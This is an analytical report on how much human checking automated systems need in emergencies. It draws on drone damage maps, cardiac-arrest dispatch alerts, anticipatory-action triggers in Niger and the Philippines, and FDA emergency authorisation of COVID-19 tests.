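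The rule is probably more useful for testing arguments than for setting a timetable. If waiting leads to 10 deaths a day, a 90-day review has to prevent 900 deaths to make up for the delay. Even if the system were certain to have a fault and the reviewers were certain to catch it, the fault would have to be one that would otherwise kill 900 people. Someone who wants a 90-day review should be able to describe such a fault or explain why the estimate of 10 deaths a day is too high.

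### The sum for a single warning

The cost–loss rule, the earlier threshold of cost divided by avoidable loss, does the same job for a single warning. Suppose that evacuating a riverside district costs $200,000 and would avoid $4 million of losses. The threshold is 5%, so officials should evacuate if the forecast gives an 8% chance of a flood and stay put if it gives 3%. (These figures are invented too.)

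Only avoidable losses count, so the calculation excludes the value of the houses, which will flood whether or not anyone leaves. A later warning prevents less loss. If only $1 million is still avoidable with an hour to go, the threshold rises to 20%.

An emergency action can take up a lot of time in total, even when each person loses only a few minutes. In October 2007 the National Weather Service began to issue tornado warnings for the area around a storm, which it expected to cut the area under warning by 70% to 75%. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, this might save 66 million hours of sheltering a year, worth $750 million. Because more precise warnings take up less of people's time, forecasters can justify issuing them when a tornado is less likely.

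False alarms, by contrast, can justify a higher threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004) modified the rule to account for fewer people obeying warnings as false alarms become more common. In their version, forecasters can do better by setting the threshold above the simple ratio of cost to loss.

The sum can also show whether an official should check a warning before it goes out. For the 8% flood forecast, suppose a check takes an hour and the delay reduces the avoidable loss by $200,000 if the flood comes. On average, the delay costs 0.08 × $200,000 = $16,000. If the official catches half of the false alarms, the check saves 0.92 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $92,000 and is clearly worthwhile. If the official catches only one false alarm in 20, the check saves $9,200, and the town would do better without it. The official may also cancel a real warning by mistake, which makes the check less worthwhile in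 both cases.

### Checking damage maps from drones

After Hurricanes Debby and Helene hit Florida in August and September 2024, a computer program mapped building damage, and people checked every result before emergency managers saw it. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes this as the first operational use of machine learning to assess building damage from drone images. Drone teams at recent disasters had delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts at the scene could reasonably examine.

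The program works on a single map that other software has stitched together from the drone's photographs, with existing building outlines laid over it. It assigns each pixel to one of five damage classes, then adds up the pixels inside each outline to label the building. The researchers trained it on 17,624 labelled buildings from six disasters and tested it on 4,092 from four others. It did much better than random guessing but still made many mistakes. It scored 0.554 on macro F1, where random guessing scored 0.175 and a perfect score is 1. Macro F1 combines how many of the program's labels are right with how many real cases it finds, averaged over the classes.

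It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, or less than three seconds each. Waiting for images caused more delay than the human check. A companion paper, *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025), reports that about a day passed on every mission between hearing that images existed and receiving them, because wireless connections were poor and the field teams had more urgent work. Even an hour of inspection would have added only about 4% to that wait.

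The inspection also caught a serious problem at Dekle Beach, where a field team had shrunk its images to send them over a weak connection. The researchers judged the program's results invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the program on the full-size images, 82.6% of the buildings received a different label. The change doesn't prove the second set of labels right, but the first set would have been a poor basis for deciding where to send help.

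The whole map was too blurred, so nobody had to check every building to find this fault. Software could reject such images automatically, before the program runs. Correcting the building outlines at Dekle Beach took more work. They did not line up with the images, and somebody had to move 46 outlines by hand, in 13 adjustments, which delayed the results. Skipping that step would have been risky, because 39.1% of the labels changed when the outlines moved.

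Manzini, Perali and Murphy call their own manual oversight unsustainable, because researchers will not be available at every disaster. The people who would take over may not look for errors in the same way. The 91 disaster practitioners the team trained asked only one question about how well the model performed. The team has not yet measured whether the system improved the response to either hurricane.

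A related program labelled roads during the same two hurricanes, covering a map of about three square miles in five minutes. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025), practitioners reported that they inspected possible damage at once but largely ignored the roads labelled clear. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it means they catch false alarms and overlook missed damage. The program was especially weak on partly blocked or damaged roads, with an F1 score of just 0.005 in testing. If it labels such a road clear, the error may go unnoticed until an ambulance reaches it.

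The practitioners also accepted a higher error rate when results came earlier, as the review-time rule would suggest, because information is worth most when people have little of it.

### Trials in emergency-call centres

On an emergency call, the dispatcher is usually the only person who has time to check the software. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of this arrangement at Copenhagen's emergency service from September 2018 to December 2019. A model analyzed calls as they happened, recalculated the chance of a cardiac arrest every second, and raised an alert when the chance passed a threshold. The system showed the alert on the dispatcher's screen in a random half of the suspected cases and recorded it without showing it in the rest.

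The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes either way. The alert came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, so they could have acted sooner if they had trusted it.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. That is probably right, but the trial was also too small to detect a modest gain. The researchers had planned for a 10-point improvement, which was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of cases.

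The dispatchers had some reason for doubt. Across the 169,049 calls that the model processed, only 17.8% of its alerts were real cardiac arrests, compared with 55.8% of the cases that dispatchers suspected. The tool also gave no explanation for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* But it detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. Following every alert would have identified 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. By the cost–loss rule, this is worthwhile if the benefit of recognising one more arrest outweighs the burden of 28 more such journeys. A city with spare ambulances might accept that more readily than a city that is short of them.

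*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat better result from a more recent trial in Sweden. The trial covered 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. In a random half, software marked the patient it rated most at risk. Staff then chose which patient to send the ambulance to, and the researchers compared that choice with a score based on vital signs, mostly taken when the ambulance arrived.

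Staff sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the tool and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have done so in 55.7%. The median time to assign the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96 with the tool, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Spangler and colleagues say the gain in accuracy can lose statistical significance if the method for filling in missing data uses a different random seed, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

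Staff overruled the software about as often when it showed high confidence as when it showed low confidence, even though its high-confidence choices were more often right. They followed it in 81.7% of high-confidence cases and 80.3% of low-confidence ones. Its choice was right 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low.

The researchers estimate that always following the tool would have raised accuracy to 72.2%. Following it only when its confidence was high, and leaving the other cases to staff, would have given 71.8%. The researchers calculated both estimates after the trial, but the figures suggest that staff could concentrate on about half the cases with almost no loss of accuracy.

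Lee and colleagues nevertheless argue that dispatchers should keep the final decision and the power to overrule the software. The two trials don't refute this, because a tool that is more accurate on average can still fail badly on an unusual call, and Copenhagen's model was down for about a quarter of calls, so dispatchers had to be able to work without it. But the trials do undermine the assumption that people who can overrule software will do so in the right cases.

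### When a human check adds only delay

People can also trust software too much. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes automation bias, in which people trust a machine's decision more because it seems objective and then become less careful themselves. This is the opposite of what happened in Copenhagen, but both make a check less useful, since people catch no errors if they approve everything and get no help from the software if they ignore every alert.

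The same researchers tested a program against people with disaster experience, including victims and volunteers, on a series of decisions about images and messages from past disasters. The program was 39% more accurate. This is some evidence that a person is not always the safer judge, but the program and the people worked separately, so the test did not measure how many of the program's errors a person would catch.

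A check is most likely to waste time when the checker has no more information than the software used. An official who studies the same flood forecast for another ten minutes will rarely find a reason to reject it, but a phone call to someone beside the river might provide one. Checks also do little about missed events if the software shows people only its alerts, because a missed event produces no alert to check.

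In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, dispatchers reported that heavy workloads and strict response-time requirements made it harder to seek guidance when they were unsure. They also got no feedback on how their assessments turned out, so they had little chance to learn which of their doubts were justified. Before a crisis, an operator can test a check by adding known errors to a practice queue and counting how many of them staff catch. If staff catch very few, removing the check may save lives.

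### Warnings drafted by AI

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, and published it. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that the graphic was inaccurate. The manager had seen the graphic before publishing it, but apparently lacked the knowledge to spot the mistake. A meteorologist could probably have checked it in minutes.

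Most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that state and local staff probably use it widely anyway. A ban that people ignore may be worse than a rule requiring them to check the output, because staff who hide their chatbot use can't ask a colleague to look over the result.

Warnings that people write without AI are often poor too. Emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave out information they assume the public has. According to PreventionWeb, they also have to fit one message into several formats during a disaster, including phone alerts of 90 and 360 characters. A fair test compares an AI draft with what a tired official would write in the same few minutes.

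Researchers are trying to make the drafts more reliable. Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025), in *CrisiText*, built a set of warning messages that follow experts' written guidelines and paired each one with three deliberately weaker versions, so that a language model can learn the difference. They also tested models on unfamiliar kinds of crisis and tested an automatic editor that corrects drafts. Such an editor can work within seconds, but it may lack current information, such as a road closure or a change in the wind.

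Much of the checking can happen before an emergency. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023) provides a common set of statements about hazards and what people should do, which officials can quickly combine into an alert. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, issued a rule requiring mobile providers that carry emergency alerts to support templates in English, 13 other languages and American Sign Language for the most common and most urgent types of alert (FCC, 2025). The written templates have blanks for details such as the agency, the place and the time.

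If experts have already approved an alert's wording and software fills in only the blanks, an official has to check a few facts instead of a whole message. The official can do this in under a minute, even if the alert is in a language they can't read. But a template may not suit an unusual disaster, and then somebody has to write and check new text under pressure.

### Matching checks to the time limit

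The time limits in the table are approximate, and a particular emergency may allow more or less.

| System | Time available | Can a person check each output? | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alerts | Seconds | No | Tests of thresholds and sensors beforehand, automatic comparison between sensors, study of false alarms and misses afterwards |
| Cardiac-arrest alerts on emergency calls | Seconds to a few minutes | Only the dispatcher already on the call | Trial on local calls, agreed rule for following alerts, feedback from patient records |
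| Ambulance priority for less urgent patients | Minutes | Yes, mainly when the software's confidence is low | Display of confidence, regular study of when staff overrule the software |
| Public warnings drafted by AI | Minutes, or hours for a hurricane | Yes, if the checker knows the hazard | Wording approved beforehand, final check of place, time and instructions |
| Flood and storm forecasts | Hours to days | Yes | Agreed cost–loss threshold, second model, reports from people on the ground |
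| Damage maps | Hours to about a day | For small areas; samples for large ones | Automatic rejection of blurred images, checks on some "no damage" labels as well as on reported damage |
| Contact tracing | Days to launch, minutes to hours for each alert | Rarely | Review alongside a release in one town, measurement of missed contacts |
| Choosing who receives aid | Days to weeks | Yes, especially for people the system leaves out | Separate error rates for each group, comparison of methods, review before the first payment |

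## Approving systems and triggers before an emergency

Advance approval means that reviewers examine a system and someone with authority permits its use before an emergency, so that it can start without a new decision. Reviewers can take much longer if they begin months ahead, when waiting usually causes no deaths.

Aid agencies have developed the idea furthest in anticipatory action, where they agree on a forecast, a plan and a budget beforehand and act before a disaster does its worst damage. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, has worked on these schemes since 2019. Its Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) has paid out more than $100 million since 2020 when the schemes' triggers were met, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, the OCHA unit that helps design them.

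### From choosing a hazard to releasing money

Designers start with a hazard that forecasters can predict well enough. OCHA decided against a formal scheme for floods in South Sudan because it had no validated flood forecasts, as its staff explain in *Anticipatory action* (2022). Designers then build or borrow a forecast model and compare its past forecasts with what happened, to estimate how often it would have triggered action and how often it would have been wrong.

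The next step is to set the threshold for action. Chad's drought scheme has two triggers. Once a month from March to June, officials check the rainfall forecast for July to September. The first trigger is a 42.5% chance of below-average rain across at least 20% of the region, which the designers expect about once in four years. In September, officials check how much vegetation has grown, and the second trigger is growth of only 80% of the long-term average. This later check is meant to catch droughts that the forecast misses, but agencies can do less by September. An earlier trigger gives them more time, but longer-range forecasts tend to be less reliable.

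The designers also choose the actions, and they can make a false alarm less harmful by picking ones that help even if the disaster never comes, such as repairing wells or giving cash to very poor households. Agencies call this a "no regrets" approach. It also justifies a lower threshold under the cost–loss rule, because a false alarm wastes less.

CERF handles funding applications and approvals before the trigger is reached. For sudden disasters such as storms, it splits the funding into a readiness stage and an action stage, and releases the second part only when the forecast is firmer. Outside experts may review the model. The agencies then wait for a forecast or measurement to pass the threshold. In theory, nobody has to decide anything at that point, although in Niger the agencies still had to submit proposals before CERF would pay, according to Anticipation Hub's *A new OCHA-facilitated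 project to protect the most vulnerable people in Niger*.

### The UN's peer review of models

In 2019 aid agencies had no common standard for judging whether a predictive model was good enough to act on. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), a consultation draft, proposed a voluntary review. An organisation that builds or plans to use a model would submit its code, a description of its methods and, if possible, its data. The Centre would then recruit unpaid experts from outside that organisation to review the model.

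The technical reviewer asks where the data came from, how the developers dealt with missing values, what they assumed, where bias could enter, and how they split the data between building and testing the model. Where possible, the reviewer also reruns the code. Another reviewer asks whether anyone can act on the result, including whether a fund will pay out on it, whether local staff have the capacity, and whether a competing model produces a different result.

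The ethical reviewer fills in a grid. The rows are the groups with a stake in the model, including the affected population, the host government, donors and aid groups. The columns are ways the model could go wrong, such as false alarms, misses, bias, secrecy and gaming (manipulating the data to get a desired result). The reviewer colours each cell to mark it as good, worrisome or bad. The grid can reveal conflicts of interest that a single accuracy score hides, since affected people may find a miss unacceptable while a donor is more worried about a false alarm.

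The Centre for Humanitarian Data tried its draft peer review framework on two models and decided that the draft concentrated too much on technical documents and might overlook matters that decision-makers cared about. *An updated peer review framework for predictive analytics* introduced standard forms in March 2020, including a "model card" that describes the model and an implementation card that describes what people will do with it. Another update followed in May 2021.

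The findings are not binding. The draft gave the client the final say on whether to publish them, and Poirier, in *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, describes the service as "advisory support". Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), a study of the framework in use, confirms that clients do not have to make the changes reviewers recommend. The service is closer to consultation than accountability by Bovens's definition, because the client controls the most likely consequence, bad publicity.

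The same study found weaknesses in the review itself. Reviewers worked in their spare time, were unsure whether they should run the code, and could see little beyond what the client sent them. Clients had a reason to leave out unflattering details. The Centre's moderator could press for those details, but only after suspecting that something was missing.

The Centre estimated in 2019 that a review would take one or two months. OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022) records one that ran from May to December 2022, and a review of a typhoon model for the Philippines lasted from September 2021 to July 2022. The Netherlands Red Cross' *Typhoon impact model* (2022) shows that the technical expert in the Philippine review finished in October and the ethical expert in November. Their first assessments therefore took only about two months, and replies and revisions took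 the other eight.

### Niger's drought trigger

The UN's drought scheme in Niger had up to $15 million available over two years. Anticipation Hub describes an early version with a national threshold of 35%, presumably the probability of drought, for the July-to-September forecast. Forecasts issued from January to March could trigger funding for measures to protect the harvest, and those issued from April to June could trigger funding for measures to reduce the drought's direct effects.

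The version that went to peer review also included a test of measured rainfall. *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (Anticipatory Action Working Group, Niger, 2023) gives the reviewers' conclusions. The technical reviewer, Mohammad Shamsudduha of University College London, considered the intended use appropriate but raised several objections. The model could miss local rain shortages, and it ignored temperature and groundwater for irrigation, which also affect whether crops fail. Its forecasts matched measured rainfall only weakly in the Maradi and Niamey regions, and the correlation was low or negative in parts of the north. Where it was negative, the model tended to forecast more rain when less fell, so following it could be worse than ignoring it.

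The review calls the model's grid of roughly five-kilometre squares appropriate in one passage and too fine in another. The second view seems more convincing because a detailed map can make a weak forecast look precise.

Andrea Romaoli Garcia, the ethical reviewer, judged a miss to be worse than a false alarm because it deprives people of timely help. A false alarm wastes money and may put donors off, but it still pays for activities that benefit people. Garcia also asked OCHA to check whether some regions had too little climate data, which could make the distribution of aid unfair.

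The review endorses hit rates, miss rates and false alarms as measures of the model's performance, but its summary of findings gives no figures for them. A donor reading that summary could not tell how many past droughts would have set off the trigger.

The 2022 drought in south-west Niger was one real test of the trigger. In early August, data showed that the region had just had its driest June and July in 30 years. This set off the trigger, and CERF released $9.5 million that month for 160,000 people, according to OCHA's *Breaking the cycle of negative coping strategies* (2024). The forecast could have released money as early as January, so it had presumably stayed below its threshold. If so, the forecast missed a drought that the rainfall measurements later detected. PreventionWeb's *Breaking the cycle of negative coping strategies* lists the value of observation-based triggers among the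 lessons of 2022.

Waiting for measured rainfall meant the money came too late to change what farmers had planted in June, though it could still help them through the hungry months ahead. By mid-September, some farmers had seen their plantings fail up to four times that season, according to OCHA's *Government and Humanitarian Community in Niger Launch Anticipatory Action for Drought-Affected Communities* (2022).

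The peer review ended in January 2023, five months after the payout. The technical evaluation was not finished until December 2022, so Shamsudduha's objections could not have affected the payment. The decisive approval came from UN officials. According to a case study by REAP, the Risk-informed Early Action Partnership, the UN's Humanitarian Coordinator in Niger had to validate the scheme and the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the head of OCHA, had to approve it.

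The review took eight months, which was probably too long. Niger's trigger can release money from January, six months before the rains, until the end of July. That leaves five months, from August to December, when a review would not delay any payments. A two-month review fits easily in that time, but an eight-month review will always overlap with a period when the trigger can release money.

### The Philippine typhoon algorithm

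The Red Cross wanted to help people in the Philippines before a typhoon reached land. 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross, built an algorithm that sorts municipalities by whether a coming storm will completely destroy more than 10% of their houses. van den Homberg, Gevaert and Georgiadou (2020), in *The Changing Face of Accountability in Humanitarianism*, describe how it works and who had to answer for it. (Van den Homberg works for 510, so the account comes partly from inside.)

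The developers trained the model on 27 past typhoons, using about 40 predictors. These include features of the storm, such as wind speed, track and rainfall, and features of the place, such as slope, population, poverty, and roof and wall materials. Each typhoon provides data on many municipalities, but 27 typhoons is still a small sample of how typhoons can behave.

People made several choices that the algorithm then applied. The developers preferred a version that gave more false alarms over one that missed damage. Staff of the German and Philippine Red Cross compared the algorithm's predictions with their own field experience, and the developers often refined it as a result. The algorithm picks only the municipalities, and a local committee in each one takes part in choosing who gets help.

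A validation committee had the most power over the algorithm. Its members came from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), the Red Cross's Climate Centre, and national societies with similar schemes. The algorithm was part of an "early action protocol", which also set out the actions and the budget. If the committee rejected the protocol, the Philippine Red Cross could not draw on the IFRC's emergency fund. The committee also routinely asks whether simple rules written by experts would work as well as machine learning.

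The committee asked for a few minor changes and approved the protocol for two years in November 2019. Typhoon Kammuri set off the trigger the next month. The committee was a forum in Bovens's sense because it could refuse the money and expected a revised protocol after each use, but all its members belonged to the movement whose work they were judging.

Others had much less say. Several government agencies sat on the technical working group, but because the government was not using the algorithm, it had no authority over it. People in typhoon areas helped choose the actions through workshops and interviews, but had no forum for questioning the developers. van den Homberg and colleagues warn that people who leave no digital trace may not appear in the data, and cannot complain because they do not know an algorithm has left them out. The Philippine Red Cross itself had not fully adopted the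 model. It had limited digital capacity, and local people had taken part in the development only occasionally.

The model's worst errors were late forecasts for two typhoons. In 2019 the forecast for Typhoon Phanfone reached the trigger only 12 hours before landfall, too late to plan any humanitarian action. In 2020 the model did not predict that Typhoon Goni would be extreme until a few hours before it struck. OCHA still used the model as the basis for its own typhoon trigger for two regions in 2021, which led to the UN peer review.

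The reviewers found that the model was weak at predicting very low and very high damage. The weakness at the high end is more worrying, since people most need to hear about the most damaging storms. The reviewers also asked how often the developers updated the data and retrained the model, how large an error was acceptable in the field, and what staff would do if the model failed. According to one sentence of the review, the model does well when storms intensify rapidly, but this contradicts the rest of that paragraph, and the writer probably left out a "not".

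Users can misread even a good forecast. The Red Cross sent out maps of expected damage 72 hours before a landfall, with text explaining the uncertainty, and decision-makers still read the maps as exact.

### How long the money takes

An agreed trigger removes the time spent deciding whether to pay, but it still takes time to transfer the money, buy supplies and reach people. OCHA's staff warn in *Anticipatory action* that if agencies have only about a week to act, moving funds from CERF to them and on to their local partners can become the bottleneck. Some actions are possible only if an agency can spend its own money first. The German aid organisation Welthungerhilfe (2025) found a similar problem in its own programme, where money and permission had to pass from the German foreign ministry through several organisations before reaching local groups.

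Agencies have more time to act in a drought, and they use it. In Niger in 2022, CERF released its money less than a month after the rainfall period ended, which PreventionWeb reports was months earlier than a normal CERF payment for drought. The Niger Red Cross, which has a separate drought scheme, reached its trigger in March 2022 and started work in April, according to ReliefWeb. The response was slower in Madagascar. PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action for drought in Southern Madagascar* reports that forecasts reached the trigger in July 2023 and that help arrived from late 2023 to mid-2024. Part of that gap may have been deliberate, since the growing season did not start until October.

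Floods on the River Niger give less warning. On 11 August 2025 the river at Niamey reached 584 cm, above the threshold of 580 cm, and triggered a scheme run by the World Food Programme (WFP) and other agencies. In the next flood season, the river stood at 577 cm on 9 December, and WFP asked for advance financing before it passed the threshold, according to the agency's *Anticipatory Action Activation Niger*. Even with this early request, WFP carried out the scheme, with cash for 83,000 people, in January 2026, more than three weeks after that reading.

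To find out how much time preparation saves, an agency needs three dates for each activation: when the trigger was met, when the money arrived, and when the first household could spend it. The third is the most important, because a fund may pay within a day but its partners may then need two months to draw up a list of recipients.

### The case for setting limits beforehand

The main argument for advance approval is that limits built into a scheme work better than oversight added later. After the trigger, a reviewer can delay a payment, block it or criticise it afterwards, whereas a designer can make the payment worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong. This is why Niger's reviewers could tolerate false alarms from a model with obvious flaws.

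An agreed rule also protects people who act on it. Van den Homberg and colleagues report that government agencies in the Philippines have been reluctant to spend money based on a forecast because the public will blame them if something goes wrong. Under the Red Cross scheme, a national society does not have to return the money if the typhoon turns away. Schemes that give more than three days' warning should also include a rule for stopping further action if the forecast changes. IFRC has a similar provision in the Niger Red Cross's drought protocol, which uses a forecast threshold of 40%.

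There is some evidence that acting early helps. OCHA's staff cite an evaluation by Pople and colleagues of cash payments before extreme flooding in Bangladesh. Three months later, households that had received cash were eating more and had better earning prospects than households that had not. This comparison mostly shows that cash is better than no cash, but the effects were largest for households that received the money earlier in the flood, which supports preparing in advance. Van den Homberg and colleagues consider it unclear whether early action is better than doing something else at another time. Mercy Corps (2026) warns that expanding anticipatory action indiscriminately could take money from longer-term work that would make people less vulnerable.

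The argument is much weaker for events nobody planned for. As of 2022, OCHA's schemes did not cover combinations of shocks, such as a drought during a war. A broader trigger does not easily solve this. In Somalia, researchers found that a trigger measuring food insecurity could reflect several causes at once, but it was then unclear which actions would help most. In South Sudan, where OCHA had no formal flood trigger, its staff still used the available data to start work in high-risk areas before the rainy season. This was useful, but it depended on people's judgement at the time, which a trigger is meant to replace.

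Models also become outdated. The typhoon algorithm treats housing and population as unchanged from one storm to the next. If families rebuild with stronger roofs, it will predict too much damage, and if an informal settlement grows up on a steep slope, it may predict too little. If climate change makes dry years more common, a trigger designed for a drought that comes once in four years will go off more often, and the fund may run out.

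Some thresholds fail in unusual cases even when everyone follows the rules. In 2016 Niger had drought insurance through African Risk Capacity, an insurance pool for African governments. The government had chosen a trigger of 2.8 million people affected. REAP reports that parts of central and south-western Niger suffered a drought that year, but the insurer's software estimated that it had affected only 570,000 people, so there was no payout. The insurance worked as agreed, but it didn't help farmers in the dry districts. Shamsudduha had a similar worry about local rain shortages in the later UN scheme.

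A case like this is a good argument for leaving officials some discretion. But they might use it to hold money back while they look for certainty, which would bring back the delay the trigger was supposed to remove. One compromise is to let officials release money when the threshold has not quite been met, as WFP tried to do on the River Niger, but stop a payment only under a rule agreed beforehand. Donors would then pay for more false alarms, which they may accept if the actions are useful even when no disaster follows.

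### Drills and expiry dates

Drills can reveal some problems before a disaster. The Red Cross in the Philippines practised strengthening shelters, moving livestock and paying people to harvest abaca, a fibre crop, before a storm. But these drills did not involve the model, so they could not have exposed its problems with Typhoons Phanfone and Goni.

To test the model as well, an agency could replay old typhoons with the forecasts that were available at each hour, and have staff start work only when the trigger is met. The replay should include the time the computer needs to run each forecast. According to a document the UN reviewers quote, this takes several hours, and the starting data are often out of date by the time the run ends. A replay of Phanfone would leave staff 12 hours, and they could find out which actions, if any, they can finish in that time.

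Expiry dates help keep schemes up to date, because a scheme has to go back to its reviewers before it can continue. The two-year limit in the Philippines is one example. Niger's authorities validated a flood scheme on 28 October 2024 and activated it on 28 November, according to WFP's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impact of the Guinean floods in Niger*. In December 2025 they approved a new version, which, according to Larsen, draws on lessons from the severe floods of 2024.

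An expiry date shortly after the storm season would give reviewers several quiet months to work on the renewal. The Philippine approval of November 2019 was due to run out in November 2021, just before the time of year when Kammuri had struck. If the renewal had been late, the Red Cross could have faced a typhoon without access to the fund.

Two years can also be too long to leave a known fault uncorrected. The Red Cross committee expects a revised protocol after an activation, but there may be no activation when a trigger misses a typhoon, so the rule could fail to cover the most serious errors. OCHA's staff recommend evaluating each trigger after every risk season, even if it did not go off. If this had been done after Goni, reviewers could have asked for changes a year before the approval expired.

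Drills and renewals help little with a hazard that nobody planned for, because there is no threshold to replay in a drill and no permission to renew. Officials then have to decide during the crisis whether to allow a system they have had little chance to test.

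## Authorising an unproven system during an emergency

In a crisis nobody planned for, an official can refuse an untested system, let anyone use it, or grant emergency authorisation, which is temporary permission based on weaker evidence than usual, normally with conditions. The best-documented example is the American scheme for medical products, which the FDA used in 2020 for hundreds of COVID-19 tests. Many developers wanted permission at once, few had good data, and every week of delay did harm. Anyone authorising software in an emergency could face the same problem.

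### What the FDA has to decide

The FDA has had the power to issue emergency use authorisations since 2004. It can use the power only after the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it, which the secretary did for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020. A product must then meet four legal tests, which the HHS Office of Inspector General lists:

1. The disease is serious or life-threatening, and its cause is the one named in the declaration.
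2. The available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
3. It is also reasonable to believe that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, given the threat from the disease.
4. No adequate, approved alternative is available.

The main concession is in the second criterion. Ordinary approval requires "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", but emergency authorisation requires only a reasonable belief that the product *may* work. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), a manufacturer's emergency application for a test runs to 100 to 200 pages, compared with about 2,000 for full approval.

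The fourth criterion did not become harder to meet as more COVID-19 products arrived. The FDA authorised more than 400 tests and sample collection devices by the end of 2021, so a test with only emergency permission evidently did not count as an "approved" alternative. This helped supply to grow, but it also meant that later tests did not have to be better than earlier ones.

The FDA attaches conditions when it authorises a test for emergency use. Developers must explain to health workers how to use the test and read its results, collect data on how well it performs, and report suspected false results. Laboratories must follow the authorised instructions, and a developer who wants to change the test must ask for permission again. The FDA can also add conditions later. In September 2021 it began requiring the developers of certain authorised tests to check whether new variants of the virus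 affected the results. A similar condition would suit a machine-learning model, since the data it receives may change during a crisis.

The FDA can revoke an authorisation if the product no longer meets the legal criteria or if safety requires it. By the end of 2021, it had revoked 16 authorisations for COVID-19 tests, including 13 at the developer's request and one for a test that had gained full approval. It revoked only two for poor performance, both for antibody tests. The FDA more often dealt with faults in other ways, and developers recalled COVID-19 tests 42 times in the same period.

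An emergency authorisation has no fixed expiry date. It lasts until the FDA revokes it or the emergency declaration behind it ends. By the end of 2021, nearly two years after the declaration, only two COVID-19 tests had full marketing authorisation. Developers may have had little reason to do the extra work for full authorisation while their emergency permission continued indefinitely.

### Diagnostic tests: use first, apply within three weeks

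At first the FDA reviewed every diagnostic test before anyone could use it. From 29 February 2020, qualified laboratories could use their own tests once they had validated them and notified the FDA. They then had 15 business days to submit a full request. The FDA did not set itself a deadline for answering.

Many of these tests had problems. Of the seven laboratories that notified the FDA in the first week, one later withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had faults in the design or validation of their tests. The FDA then analysed 125 requests from laboratories and found such faults in 82.

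The FDA made a similar offer to commercial manufacturers on 16 March, but most of them chose to wait for authorisation. One developer that went ahead told the HHS Office of Inspector General that insurers would not pay for its test until it was authorised. Authorised tests also qualified for some legal protection against claims for damages. Payment and liability rules may therefore have encouraged companies to wait for review even though the FDA no longer required it. A government could use the same incentives for AI, for example by paying for an unreviewed system only during a short trial.

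States also took on some of the reviewing. By April 2021, six states had authorised 91 laboratories, which had developed 121 tests for active infection. All six based their reviews on the FDA's guidance, so their standards had a common basis.

### Antibody tests: no application at all

An antibody test looks for signs of past infection and can't diagnose a current one. The FDA thought such tests would mainly help scientists learn how far the virus had spread, and it wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests. On 16 March it therefore allowed developers to distribute antibody tests to certain laboratories without ever requesting authorisation. Developers had to validate the test, notify the FDA and supply some information with the test, including a statement that the FDA had not reviewed it.

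By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market under this policy. Some performed badly. Others came with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or that the FDA had approved them. When the agency changed the policy in early May, it had reviewed only 12.

A modest error rate can make an antibody test nearly useless while few people have had the disease. Suppose that 5% of a town has had the virus, and that a test gives a false positive to 10% of those who have not. Among 1,000 people, at most 50 get a correct positive result and 95 get a false one. About two-thirds of the people who test positive have never been infected, and some of them may take fewer precautions because they think they are immune. (These figures are invented, but the FDA did later advise people not to use antibody tests to judge their immunity.)

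On 4 May the FDA told commercial manufacturers of antibody tests to request authorisation within 10 business days, even for tests already on sale. They could keep selling while they waited for a decision, but those that chose not to apply had to stop distributing their tests. The National Cancer Institute had begun evaluating the tests in its own laboratories, and the FDA published the results. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the authorisation requests for tests the institute had evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

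The FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted products by November 2020 and 268 by the end of July 2021. The second figure exceeds the number on the market at the end of April 2020, so at least 104 of the removed tests must have joined the list later. The May rule probably removed many weak tests, but it did not keep new ones off the market, because a company could still start selling before anyone had reviewed its data. FDA officials later described the March policy as "flawed".

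| Rule | Tests covered | Needed before use | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency authorisation | Any COVID-19 test | FDA permission | 2 authorisations revoked for poor performance by the end of 2021 |
| Notice, then a request within 15 business days | Laboratories' own diagnostic tests from 29 February 2020, commercial ones from 16 March | Validation and notice | Design or validation faults in 82 of 125 laboratory requests |
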